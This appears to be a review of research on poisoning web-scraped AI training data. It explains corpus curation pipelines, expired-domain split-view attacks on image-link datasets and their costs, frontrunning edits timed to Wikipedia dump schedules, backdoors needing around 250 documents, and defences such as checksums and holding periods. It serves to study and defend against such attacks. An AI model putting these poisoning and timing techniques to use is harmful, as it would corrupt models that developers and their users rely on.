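# Poisoning Web-Scraped Training Data: What Share of a Corpus an Outsider Can Control, and at What Cost

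## How web corpora are built, and what it means to control part of one

Data poisoning means placing content in training data to change how the trained model behaves. AI systems that produce text or images learn first from a pretraining corpus, a collection of text or images far too large for anyone to look through, and most of it comes from the public web. Almost anyone can publish on the web, so a person with no access to a developer's computers might still alter what the developer's next model learns. How much of the corpus an outsider can control, and at what cost, depends on how pages get from the web into a training run.

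### From a web page to a trained model

Before a web page can be used to train a model, a crawler (a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds) has to fetch it. Many developers get their web text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the web since 2008 and gives the archive away. It publishes a new crawl about once a month. The August 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, including 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). Even a crawl this large covers only part of the web. The crawler obeys robots.txt files, in which site owners state what crawlers may visit, and it favours addresses near the centre of the web's network of links, so it may well miss a page that nobody links to.

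A curation pipeline then turns the crawled pages into a corpus, and most developers do not publish theirs. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and code behind its Olmo language models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for each stage. The pipeline started with 104 crawls containing 252.6 billion documents, where a document is one saved copy of one page. Software extracted the main text and discarded the page's code. A blocklist then removed addresses known for spam or adult content, simple rules removed pages that were too short, too long, repetitive or full of symbols, and a language classifier removed pages not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion, deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion, and finally cutting recurring passages left 9.7 billion.

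So just under 4% of the documents got through. A distinct page, such as the radio guide, has a better chance than that, because Common Crawl captures the same sites month after month and deduplication removes the extra captures but keeps one. These counts alone are not enough to work out how much better.

*CuraWeb* (2026) started with 184.9 billion documents from crawls dated 2013 to 2024. Removing exact duplicates left 41.4 billion, and a blocklist then removed only about 5% of those, before further cleaning. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) added language models that score every page on factual accuracy, among other criteria. Those scores are a different kind of obstacle to a planted falsehood than a rule about punctuation. But they were meant to improve the quality of the text, and the reported benefit is more efficient learning, which doesn't show whether the graders would catch a plausible lie.

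Ettinger and colleagues sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics and 20 tiers of estimated quality, then included the best pages up to seven times and left out the worst. The finished mix holds 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens, the word pieces that a model processes. Common Crawl supplies 76.1% of the tokens, and academic PDFs and computer code make up most of the rest.

Pretraining on this mix teaches the model to predict text. Ettinger and colleagues followed it with a shorter stage they call midtraining, on 100 billion tokens that lean towards mathematics, code and question answering, though about 22% of them still come from high-scoring Common Crawl pages. Post-training, a set of smaller stages, then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent using worked examples, comparisons of better and worse answers, and rewards for correct results. Hardly any of this is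 crawled text. If the radio guide affects the model, it does so before post-training, and the effect has to persist through all the training that follows.

### URL lists, snapshots and stored crawls

Web data changes hands in three forms, and an outsider meets different obstacles in each.

Image collections are often shared as URL-list datasets, which contain web addresses and captions, so each user must download the images separately. The best-known, LAION-5B, consists of 5.86 billion pairs of image links and captions extracted from pages in Common Crawl (*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, 2026). Storage and copyright are two reasons for the format. *DEJIMA* (2025) describes a plan to release a Japanese collection as addresses without images because of the licensing terms of the original pages.

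A list fixes the image addresses, but the images behind them can change. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes what a listed address serves after the dataset's makers have looked at it and before its users download it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that $60 spent on expired domain names would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two such datasets. The makers' own filters don't prevent this, because they check the original images and not any later replacements. LAION's makers, for example, discarded small and malformed images and scored how well each remaining image matched its caption, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), but they ran those checks only on the images they saw.

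Images at listed addresses also change or disappear with no attacker involved. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues rechecked the addresses in a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. They found 2.9 million still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly, as expected given how often sites resize and re-encode pictures. The crawl log in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) covers 371.8 million addresses from DataComp. By April 2026, 76.1% of them had returned a file and 2.9% had failed because the domain name was unknown. That 2.9% does not measure the share an outsider could buy, because a failed lookup can be temporary and a lapsed name may not be for sale. A dataset that ships the images themselves, as *MONET* (2026) does with 103.8 million pairs, prevents split-view poisoning, but it would still contain anything planted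 before its makers downloaded the images.

The Wikimedia Foundation publishes complete copies of Wikipedia each month on its *Wikimedia Downloads* page, and developers use these snapshots instead of the live site. Volunteer editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before they do keeps the vandalized version permanently. Frontrunning poisoning exploits this by making an edit just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot keeps what editors later remove. Developers do little curation afterward. Ettinger and colleagues stripped the markup from their Wikipedia text and dropped entries of 25 words or fewer, which was far less processing than they applied to their web pages.

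Common Crawl distributes a stored crawl whose files are "immutable once written", so a person who later buys a domain cannot change the copies already saved. Planted content has to be on the live page when the crawler visits, and the outsider decides neither which pages it visits nor when. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted earlier version to check a page against and no curator able to spot a malicious change. They group it with Wikipedia because both give every user the same files, but for an outsider the two have little in common. Wikipedia has watchful editors, a public timetable and light filtering. Text planted in a stored crawl faces no such editors, but it may not be collected, and most of the filtering happens after collection.

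### Training and retrieval

A chatbot can repeat a planted claim that never entered any training corpus, because many chatbots use retrieval, a live search for web pages while they answer. A page found this way shapes the answer without changing the model. OpenAI runs separate programs for training and retrieval. GPTBot collects pages that may be used for training, OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User visits a page when a user's question calls for it. Site owners can allow OAI-SearchBot and block GPTBot.

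A page planted for retrieval can work as soon as the search system finds it, and stops working once the page disappears or drops out of the results. A page planted for training has no effect until a developer trains a model on it. After that, deleting the page doesn't change the model, and Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that removing the effect may mean training again from scratch. The two routes can use the same crawl data, however. OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes where a site allows both, and Common Crawl notes that both search indexers and model developers use its data. A false claim in a chatbot's answer is weak evidence, on its own, that anyone poisoned the training data, because the claim may have come from a retrieved page.

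### What a claim of feasibility has to show

Carlini and colleagues complained of an "exceptionally vast literature" that assumes the attacker can modify the training set and studies what follows. That skips most of what an outsider would find hard. Showing that outsiders can poison a model requires showing that their content enters the corpus, survives curation, and changes the model.

Graf and colleagues turned the first two into a calculation. They treat the path into a corpus as a chain of conditions and multiply the probabilities:

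P(included) = P(page accepts the content) × P(crawl and text extraction keep it) × P(filters keep it)

The inclusion probability, *p*, is the chance that one attempted placement on the web ends up in the finished corpus. It is the product of the probabilities of getting through each step, given that the content got through the steps before it. Suppose, with invented figures, that one attempt in ten gets the content onto a page, extraction keeps it half the time, and one in twenty of the extracted copies passes the filters. The inclusion probability is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.25%. An outsider who wants *n* documents in the corpus needs about *n*/*p* attempts, so 10,000 documents would take 4 million attempts. The estimate applies only to one kind of placement and one pipeline. Stricter filters can multiply the number of attempts needed even if nothing on the web changes.

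Whether the content changes the model is a separate question that only training can answer. The answer depends on the dose, the behaviour the outsider wants, and how much of the effect post-training removes. Graf and colleagues measure inclusion per document but set the dose in their training experiments per token, so the two sets of results cannot be combined directly.

### Four measures of control

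Researchers measure how much of a corpus an outsider controls as a share of its documents, a share of its tokens, an absolute number of documents, or a share of the material on one topic. "Poison rate" can mean the poisoned share of either documents or tokens, and a reader who isn't told the unit can misjudge the figure by a factor of ten or more.

Suppose a corpus has 1 billion documents and 1 trillion tokens, an average of 1,000 tokens per document. An outsider has planted 10,000 pages in it, each 500 tokens long and about repairing old radios. The corpus holds 40,000 documents on that subject, including the planted ones. The outsider controls 0.001% of all documents and 25% of those on radio repair. The token share is the document share times the average length of a planted document, divided by the average length of all documents, which here is 0.001% × 500 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0005%.

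If the developer then builds a corpus ten times as large from the same kinds of source, and the outsider does nothing more, the number of genuine radio pages grows from 30,000 to 300,000.

| Measure | 1 billion documents | 10 billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| Planted documents | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of all documents | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| Share of all tokens | 0.0005% | 0.00005% |
| Share of documents on radio repair | 25% | 3.2% |

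If the developer had grown the corpus by adding computer code and text in other languages, with no new radio pages, the last row would have stayed at 25%.

Which of these measures matters depends on how models learn. If a model's behaviour follows the poison rate, a larger corpus protects it by diluting the poison, but dilution doesn't help if behaviour follows the absolute number of poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors (hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger) with about 250 documents, regardless of the size of the model or corpus. The topic share matters most where little genuine material exists. Graf and colleagues suggest that less-resourced languages are exposed because an outsider can more easily saturate the text available in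 them.

The gap between document share and token share widens when the planted text is only part of a page. If the outsider leaves 50-token comments on 10,000 pages that belong to other people, the share of affected documents is still 0.001%, but the token share falls to 0.00005%. Repetition can instead raise the token share. A pipeline that used each of the outsider's 500-token pages seven times, and the average page once, would raise their token share to about 0.0035% without changing the number of distinct documents.

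In real corpora, too, a source's share depends on whether documents or tokens are counted, and at what stage. In the pool of text that Ettinger and colleagues assembled, Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks account for 0.067% of the documents and 0.04% of the tokens. In the final training mix, their share of the tokens is still 0.04%, but their share of the documents rises to about 0.11%, because sampling dropped about two-thirds of the web pages and only about a third of the Wikipedia and Wikibooks documents.

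### Kinds of evidence

Audits of published datasets and timing analyses measure how much an outsider could have changed, whether or not anyone did. Simulations estimate inclusion probability for the pipeline that the researchers ran, which may be quite different from those of commercial developers. Traces in web archives and finished corpora can establish that real planted material reached them, and documentary records can establish who published it and why, but neither can show an effect on a model. For that, researchers need controlled training runs, in which they know exactly how much planted material they included, usually with models much smaller than commercial ones. Audits of deployed chatbots test commercial systems and can show that a chatbot repeats a claim, but tracing the claim to its source is much harder, especially now that developers have grown cautious about disclosing their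 training data.

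## Audits of image datasets: how much expired domains put up for sale

Domain names are leased, and when a holder stops paying, anyone can lease the name next. The new holder controls what every address under that name serves, including image addresses copied into a dataset years earlier. The makers of a URL-list dataset usually publish the list once and don't update it, so it goes out of date as domains expire. Criminals exploited expired domains before anyone tried this on training data, for example by taking over the old domains of closed banks.

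Releasing a list of image addresses instead of the images themselves can save hundreds of terabytes of storage. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) released the 12.8 billion image-caption pairs of *DataComp* this way. According to the download instructions, the list takes up 3 terabytes and the images take up 450.

### Counting lapsed domains

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of the best-known datasets an outsider could take over by buying expired domains. They looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August 2022, each time from two data centres. They treated a domain as expired only if all four lookups reported that the name did not exist, so a server that was down for a day would not have counted.

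The audit counted a domain as buyable if it had expired and at least one registrar (a company that sells leases on domain names) was offering it in August 2022. It excluded names that speculators already held, because buying from a speculator is often slow and expensive.

They then ranked the buyable domains by the number of listed images each one hosted per dollar of its price, and selected from the top until they had spent a hypothetical $1,000. The shares are lower bounds because they asked for prices on only the top 10,000 domains in each dataset. The table gives a selection. Its last column is approximate because it multiplies the size of each list by the buyable share.

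| Dataset | Released | Listed images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Images that buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | 190 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 200,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 14,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 750,000 |
| MMC4 | 2023 | 375 million | 0.14% | at least 0.01% | 38,000 |
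| RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 million | 0.24% | at least 0.02% | 55,000 |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 million | 0.09% | at least 0.01% | 35,000 |

Carlini and colleagues conclude that older datasets are easier to poison because more of their domains have had time to lapse. That holds broadly, but COYO-700M is a year younger than LAION-400M and has about twice the buyable share. The ranking also changes if one counts images instead of shares. PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces, has the highest buyable share in this selection, yet $1,000 would buy fewer than 200 of its images, compared with around 750,000 in COYO-700M.

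Carlini and colleagues later added MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC, which came out after the first version of the audit. RefinedWeb is an odd entry because it was built to train a language model. The audit counts images on expired domains, so RefinedWeb's 0.02% presumably refers to image links, not text.

The paper's text gives a buyable share of 0.02% to 0.79% across the ten datasets, but its table gives 0.01% to 0.61%. Under either range, a private person could use their savings to buy between about 0.01% and just under 1% of any of these datasets.

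Some domains in an image list can already be for sale on the day the list is released. COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, while Carlini and colleagues were writing their paper. They audited it that day and found that $1,000 would buy control of 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, long enough for some of the earliest domains to lapse before release. The release-day audit is useful because audits of older lists may overstate the risk to people who downloaded them early, before many domains had lapsed.

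### What $60 buys

At the prices a registrar quoted in July 2023, $60 would have bought expired domains hosting 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 of 408 million images, at roughly 0.15 cents each.

The average cost per image rises with the budget, because a buyer starts with the domains that offer the most images per dollar. If $60 buys 41,000 images and $1,000 buys about 200,000, the average falls from about 680 images per dollar to 200. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of LAION-400M, or 2.9 million images, so nobody could buy more than that by this route, whatever the budget, until more domains expired.

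Carlini and colleagues also write that $60 would buy at least 0.01% of "each dataset". This is harder to reconcile with their table, where $1,000 buys only about 0.01% of MMC4 or OBELISC. In a figure caption they write that $60 is often enough, which fits the table better.

The $60 pays to hold the domains for a year. The buyer has to keep them until somebody downloads the list but doesn't need to know when that will be, and the payment covers every download that year. The buyer controls only the images, though, because the captions are part of the published list and an outsider can't change them.

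### Who still downloads the lists

Buying an expired domain affects only people who download the images afterwards. To find out how many such downloads still happen, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset, the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random. Their server logged every request and returned "not found" for images, so no downloader received a substitute picture. A notice on each site offered to return the domain to its previous owner, but nobody got in touch.

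From August 2022 the server received about 15 million requests a month. Ordinary visitors and web crawlers also request old URLs, so to identify dataset downloads, the researchers counted only cases where a single network address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including some from each of the six, and where at least half of its requests to those domains were for images in the dataset. For CC3M, the 2018 list of 3.3 million images, 2,401 network addresses requested images in a typical month, and 64 passed both tests. The paper's table gives a more conservative figure for CC3M of at least 29 downloads a month.

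The order of the requests supports the method. Conceptual 12M lists its addresses in random order, but many visitors requested them in exactly that order, from first to last. A program would probably not do this unless it was working through the list. Some visitors finished within hours and others took weeks.

Over six months, Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Elsewhere they give the logging period as twelve months, so the monthly rate is uncertain. LAION-400M had at least 10 downloads a month, and in slides for a talk on the work, they put Conceptual 12M at more than 33.

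These counts probably miss many exposed users, because the 90% test excludes anyone who spread a download over several network addresses or fetched only part of a list. Partial downloads are common for the largest lists, which are often used to make smaller ones. LAION-Aesthetics, for instance, consists almost entirely of images from a two-billion-image part of LAION-5B. But a download doesn't necessarily lead to a trained model, and the logs can't be used to determine who the downloaders were, what they built, or whether anybody used the result.

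### Looking for earlier buyers

The weakness had existed for years, so Carlini and colleagues searched for signs that someone had already exploited it. Such an attack would leave a domain that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now served different images.

The researchers had the original images for CC3M. When they compared how the images looked, only one domain hosting more than ten of them fitted the pattern. A speculator had bought it and was answering every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of the files found two more domains, but in both cases the original owner had let the name lapse, renewed it, and re-encoded the images.

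LAION-400M was harder to check because the researchers had no original files, only the numerical summaries that a model had computed from each image at release. They compared these summaries with two later downloads and found that about 183 million images, on 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains, had changed by August 2022. They examined a few thousand of those domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none looked malicious.

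The search found no evidence of an attack. This is fairly reassuring for CC3M but much less so for LAION-400M, where the search covered perhaps one changed domain in a thousand, and an attacker who replaced a few hundred images would easily go unnoticed among 183 million harmless changes. The search also ended in 2022, before the paper made the method widely known.

### A simulated attack on CLIP

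Carlini and colleagues also ran one experiment to test whether such a small share of images can alter a model. They used CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions and can then label a new picture by choosing the words that fit it best. Earlier poisoning experiments on such models used datasets of 3 million images and let the attacker write the captions. LAION-400M is more than a hundred times larger, and the attacker cannot change its captions.

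Because the captions were fixed, the researchers looked for 1,000 image-caption pairs on buyable domains with the right label already in the caption, and did this for each of ten labels. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced all 1,000 images for a label with a single unrelated picture, to try to make a model trained on the data give that picture the false label. They used the same method to try to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, reject ten harmless pictures, this time replacing images whose captions LAION's metadata marked as unsafe. The domains for each experiment would have cost no more than $1,000 in total.

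The researchers then trained one model on the whole altered dataset. The model gave six of the ten pictures the false label. The safety filter, which relies on the same kind of matching, wrongly flagged about 90% of the harmless pictures.

Each target needed 1,000 images out of roughly 400 million, or 0.00025% of the image-caption pairs. An appendix to the paper gives a tenth of that rate, apparently by mistake. For $60, an attacker can buy 0.01% of the dataset, forty times as much as one target needed. That $60 would not necessarily pay for forty attacks, because this attack needs particular captions and the cheapest images come with whatever captions they happen to have. The 10,000 images in the labelling experiment may have cost up to ten cents each, against 0.15 cents for images bought without regard to captions.

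The experiment tested only ten targets of each kind in a single training run, so the success rates could easily differ in another run. It also assumed that every replaced image would reach the model, but developers who filter images after downloading them might stop many. Gadre and colleagues, for example, tested filters that discard pairs whose image and caption match poorly, and a picture paired with 1,000 unrelated captions should score badly. Deduplication might also remove most of the copies. The 60% success rate is therefore not an estimate of an attacker's chances against a developer who does either.

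Each attack also changed only how a model judged one chosen picture, which is a much smaller effect than making the model worse in general or giving it a new behaviour across many inputs.

### Checksums and what they cost

A simple defence is for the dataset's makers to publish a checksum, or cryptographic hash, for every image. A checksum is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the string. The downloading program can recalculate each checksum and discard any image that doesn't match, including one substituted by someone who bought the domain.

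In 2022 hardly anyone checked that downloaded images matched the originals. PubFig and FaceScrub, two old collections of faces, had checksums, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. LAION-5B came with checksums of the addresses and captions, which do not protect the images. COYO-700M used a perceptual hash, a looser fingerprint that tolerates harmless changes such as resizing, but researchers had already shown that an attacker can fool such fingerprints.

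Carlini and colleagues notified the makers of all ten datasets, and six now come with proper image checksums, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. They also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that accounted for about three-quarters of the download traffic they had logged.

But checksum matching also discards many harmless images, because ordinary websites often change their images. A CC3M user who required matching checksums in 2023 would have lost 1.8 million of the 2.9 million images still online, leaving a third of the original dataset. Carlini and colleagues had looked for the attack in CC3M and not found it. When they told LAION-400M's makers about the problem, the makers released the checksums as an option. Carlini and colleagues explain the choice by saying that "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

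Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which accepted the paper, raised the related objection that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it exposes no fundamental flaw in established security. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked this protection, as did three more released after their paper became public. The reviewers are right that nothing here is new to security engineering, but the reply is more persuasive as an account of how people built and downloaded image datasets. The CC3M figures explain why the protection stayed missing.

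### Newer lists and newer downloads

Gadre and colleagues later followed the advice and published a SHA-256 checksum for every image in their 12.8-billion-pair pool, so that users can check that they have the same images the makers downloaded. Users can't tell from the checksums whether those were the images the captions originally described, because the makers took addresses and captions from Common Crawl snapshots dating from 2014 to 2022 and downloaded the images only afterwards. A domain could have changed hands in between, and its new owner could have replaced the image before the makers calculated its checksum. Carlini and colleagues state that the defence works only if the maker calculates the checksum before any attack.

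Published checksums also help only those who use them, and an April 2026 crawl that re-downloaded part of DataComp was very probably run without them. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* reports that the crawl fetched 282.9 million files and rejected 129.8 million because the images were too small. It kept 147.0 million of the remaining 153.1 million, so at most 6.1 million (4%) can have failed for any other reason, including a checksum mismatch. More than 60% of the surviving CC3M images had changed after five years, so it would be surprising if so few of DataComp's had changed after three.

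The same crawl is the closest thing to a later count of lapsed domains. Its domain lookups failed 2.9% of the time, which is higher than the expired share Carlini and colleagues found in any of the large lists in 2022. A higher figure is expected for older links, but one failed lookup is a weaker test than their four.

Smaller projects, too, still depend on lists of image addresses. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding a set of 100,000 images from Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs published as addresses and labels. The download software checked that each file had arrived complete, and when a link failed, it tried another of the 1.7 million available. These checks protect against broken files and error pages, but they would accept a valid picture served by the new owner of an expired domain.

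*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a similar procedure for sampling 10,000 LAION images. The researchers checked whether each image was still available on its server and drew replacements for those that were not. They used a filtered version of the dataset because LAION had withdrawn the original after the discovery of links to suspected child sexual abuse material.

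The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, has about 5.5 billion pairs. LAION made it by removing 2,236 links that matched lists of known illegal images and addresses, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*. Removing these links does not protect against expired domains, because the remaining addresses can still change owners, but it shows that dataset makers can revise a list after publication when they have a strong enough reason.

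Like MONET, CommonCatalog avoids the problem by shipping the images themselves, which are openly licensed. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) gives link rot and unclear copyright as reasons for this choice. The makers must leave out images they have no right to distribute, which rules out much of what LAION links to.

In joint guidance, NSA (2025), the American signals intelligence agency, and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain repeat the $60 and $1,000 prices from 2022 and 2023 without measuring them again. They advise dataset makers to publish checksums and users to discard whatever doesn't match. They also advise makers to re-download their images periodically and verify any that have changed. In LAION-400M, 183 million images changed within a year, too many for any team to verify by hand.

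The download tool img2dataset may also no longer be actively maintained. As of April 2025, ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed no code changes to it since August 2024.

### Why the prices don't carry over to text

The audit's prices apply to datasets whose image addresses are public and whose images each user must download. Gadre and colleagues note that many image collections, including the one OpenAI used for CLIP, are proprietary. An attacker would have to guess which addresses are in a proprietary collection, and the owner may have downloaded the images long ago.

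The prices also leave out people who do not need to buy anything. Someone who already runs a website can replace its images at any time, and artists do something similar with their own work when they use Nightshade, a tool that alters pictures to mislead models trained on them. Carlini and colleagues also did not count attackers who break into a live site. For the public lists, their figures therefore understate how much outsiders as a group could change.

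Buying expired domains mostly doesn't work against text corpora, because most of them contain the pages themselves, as Common Crawl's stored files do. The $60 buys control of addresses already on a dataset's list, and most text corpora have no such list.

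## Timing studies of Wikipedia: edits that outlive their removal in a snapshot

An unwelcome edit to a Wikipedia article may last only a few minutes, whereas the buyer of an expired domain controls it for a year. Frontrunning poisoning still works because the edit only has to be live when the article is copied into a snapshot, or dump. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site, so people who want its text in bulk have to use the dumps.

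An outsider who ignored the dump schedule would almost never get a short-lived edit into a snapshot. English Wikipedia had two dumps a month in 2022, so a five-minute edit made at a random time had only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being live when the dump program copied that article.

### Predicting when a dump reaches an article

Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could do far better than that. The dumps began on the 1st and the 20th of each month, and the Wikimedia Foundation published live statistics on their progress. Knowing the start time wasn't enough to time an edit, because each dump took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, each processing its own block of articles in order of ID number. An edit could therefore miss the dump while a later edit to a different article got in.

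The programs that created the dumps ran at a steady speed, so the timing of one dump helped predict the next. If a program reached an article five hours after one dump began, it would reach that article about five hours after the next one began.

The dumps don't record when the program copied each article, so the researchers worked it out from the public edit history. The program must have copied an article after the last edit that appears in the dump and before the first edit that doesn't. Those two edits are often days apart, but the program copies articles in order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrow the interval. The researchers fitted a straight line through the narrowed intervals, and on average the line was no more than 27 minutes from the farther end of an interval. When they used the line to forecast the next dump, most forecasts fell within about 30 minutes of the time they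 later reconstructed. Adding the two errors, they concluded that an outsider could time an edit to within an hour, on average, of when the program copies the article.

### How long unwelcome edits last

Carlini and colleagues used past edits to estimate how quickly Wikipedia's editors undo changes. Vandalising articles and timing the response would have been the most accurate method, but they considered it unethical. They collected every edit from January 2021 to June 2022 and picked out those whose comments contained phrases that editors commonly use when they undo a change. They took the time since the previous edit to the same article as the lifetime of the undone edit.

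Editors undid half of these edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. About 32% lasted more than an hour, so an edit made an hour too early would still have a fair chance of being on the page when the snapshot program reached it.

These lifetimes may well be too short. Editors sometimes undo an edit older than the most recent one, and the method then understates how long the bad text stood. The sample also omits edits that nobody noticed. But it includes ordinary edits that another editor disliked, and volunteers may catch crude vandalism faster than those. They would presumably also respond differently to thousands of malicious edits in one day than to scattered ones.

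### Where the 6.5% comes from

A malicious edit fails if it comes after the program has copied the article, or if it comes so early that an editor undoes it first. Carlini and colleagues estimated the share of edits that would escape both:

share included = average over all articles of (1 if the edit is certainly in time, otherwise 0) × (chance that nobody has undone it yet)

When the copying time was uncertain, the researchers assumed whichever time was worse for the attacker. Suppose the edit history shows that the program copied an article between 14:00 and 14:50. An edit at 14:10 might have been in time, but the formula counts it as a failure. An edit at 13:40 counts as in time, and the formula then uses the chance that it survives until 14:50, the latest possible copying time. The researchers also tried moving all the edits earlier or later by the same amount relative to the forecasts,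 and kept the adjustment that gave the best result. That result was 6.5%.

Carlini and colleagues write that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, but the figure makes more sense as the success rate of a single well-timed edit, which is close to what Graf and colleagues call an inclusion probability. The formula behind it averages over every article, so it assumes one malicious edit to each. English Wikipedia has more than 6 million articles, and editing them all in the day or so that a dump takes would mean about 70 edits a second. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that rate limits and IP bans would probably keep anyone from reaching 6.5%.

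The estimate is probably too low as a success rate because it rests on pessimistic assumptions and allows only one attempt per article, whereas an outsider interested in a few articles could keep trying. The researchers admit that they "cheat" by choosing the best adjustment with hindsight, but they think an attacker could find a good value from older dumps.

The study gives no dollar cost. Editing is free, but an outsider would have to do the work and replace any accounts that Wikipedia bans. Edits that nobody undoes don't need to be timed just before a snapshot. Examples include the links to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian propaganda sites, that have turned up in Wikipedia articles.

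### What 6.5% of Wikipedia amounts to in a corpus

Carlini and colleagues say 6.5% is orders of magnitude more than the roughly 0.01% of training data that earlier poisoning attacks required. The comparison holds for a model trained on Wikipedia alone. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, came fairly close, since Wikipedia supplied over 75% of its training words. Most newer corpora are much larger and draw on the whole web. The table multiplies Wikipedia's share of four corpora by 6.5%.

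| Corpus | Wikipedia's share | 6.5% of Wikipedia, as a share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText | all of it | 6.5% |
| BERT's training text | over 75% of words | about 5% |
| The Pile (2020) | 1.5% | about 0.1% |
| Dolma 3, the pool behind Olmo 3 | 0.067% of documents | about 0.004% |

So an equally successful attack on Wikipedia would have affected roughly a thousand times as large a share of BERT's training text as of Dolma 3, where the share falls below the 0.01% that Carlini and colleagues cite. Graf and colleagues object to studying Wikipedia at all for the same reason, noting that 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3 come from Common Crawl.

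Even these shares overstate the attacker's control, because they count a whole article as poisoned when an edit might change only one sentence. Repeating Wikipedia in the training data would raise the attacker's share of the corpus. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial data service, mentions the option of including Wikipedia several times, as the makers of the Pile reportedly did. In the final Olmo 3 mix, where Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up about 0.11% of the documents, the 6.5% would be about 0.007% of all documents.

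Dilution matters less if an attack's success depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents, as Souly and colleagues found for a backdoor that needed about 250. At a success rate of 6.5%, an outsider would need about 3,800 well-timed edits to get that many altered articles into a dump. That is a lot of work, but far less than editing every article. The 250 edited articles might not have the same effect, because the researchers designed their documents to create a backdoor.

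### Other languages

Wikipedia makes up a larger share of the training data in languages with less text on the web. Google trained the multilingual version of BERT entirely on Wikipedia, in 104 languages. Carlini and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 35 of the 39 other languages in Wiki-40B, a dataset for multilingual models. They couldn't get the German, Chinese and Czech dumps for the period, and Tagalog had too little data.

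The estimated success rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. In 22 of the 35 languages, the rate was higher than in English. Carlini and colleagues attribute most of the difference to timing. A smaller Wikipedia takes less time to copy, so the copying times vary less from article to article. It also changes less between dumps, which keeps the copying speed steadier and the forecasts more accurate. Some larger Wikipedias, such as Spanish and Italian, had rates close to that of English.

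The lowest figures don't necessarily mean that those Wikipedias are safe. Slovak and Slovenian articles get few edits, so the time each article was copied can only be estimated within a wide interval, and the formula counts that uncertainty as failure by the attacker. The reversion data are also rougher than for English. The researchers, none of whom was an active contributor to any Wikipedia, built a list of reversion phrases for each language and caught only some of the reversions.

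### Random order and holding periods

Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikimedia copy the articles in random order. An outsider who couldn't predict when an article would be copied would have to keep the edit in place throughout the dump to be sure the snapshot included it. They took 2.5 hours as the average time editors need to detect vandalism and calculated that a random order spread over 24 hours would protect 1 − 2.5/24, or 89.5%, of articles.

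That leaves 10.5% exposed. The 6.5% figure for no defence is lower because it is a deliberate underestimate, which 10.5% is not. A fairer baseline is the 32% of undone edits that lasted over an hour, and a random order would cut the attacker's success to about a third of that. A random order is unlikely to block more than 89.5% of undone edits, because a tenth of them lasted more than a day and would get in whatever the order. The calculation also assumes that the outsider doesn't use more accounts to put the edit back after an editor removes it.

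The other proposal is to hold each snapshot before releasing it and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the snapshot. Only corrections from trusted editors would be applied, since otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text.

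A holding period protects better than a random order, because an edit that somebody undoes within the day fails however well the outsider timed it. It does not stop edits that nobody notices. Carlini and colleagues expect attackers to choose quiet articles or languages with few moderators, or to make changes that look valid to a human reader and affect only a model. A developer could get a similar benefit without waiting for Wikimedia by taking the full edit history and using each article as it stood some weeks earlier, minus anything editors have since undone.

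### What Wikimedia has changed since

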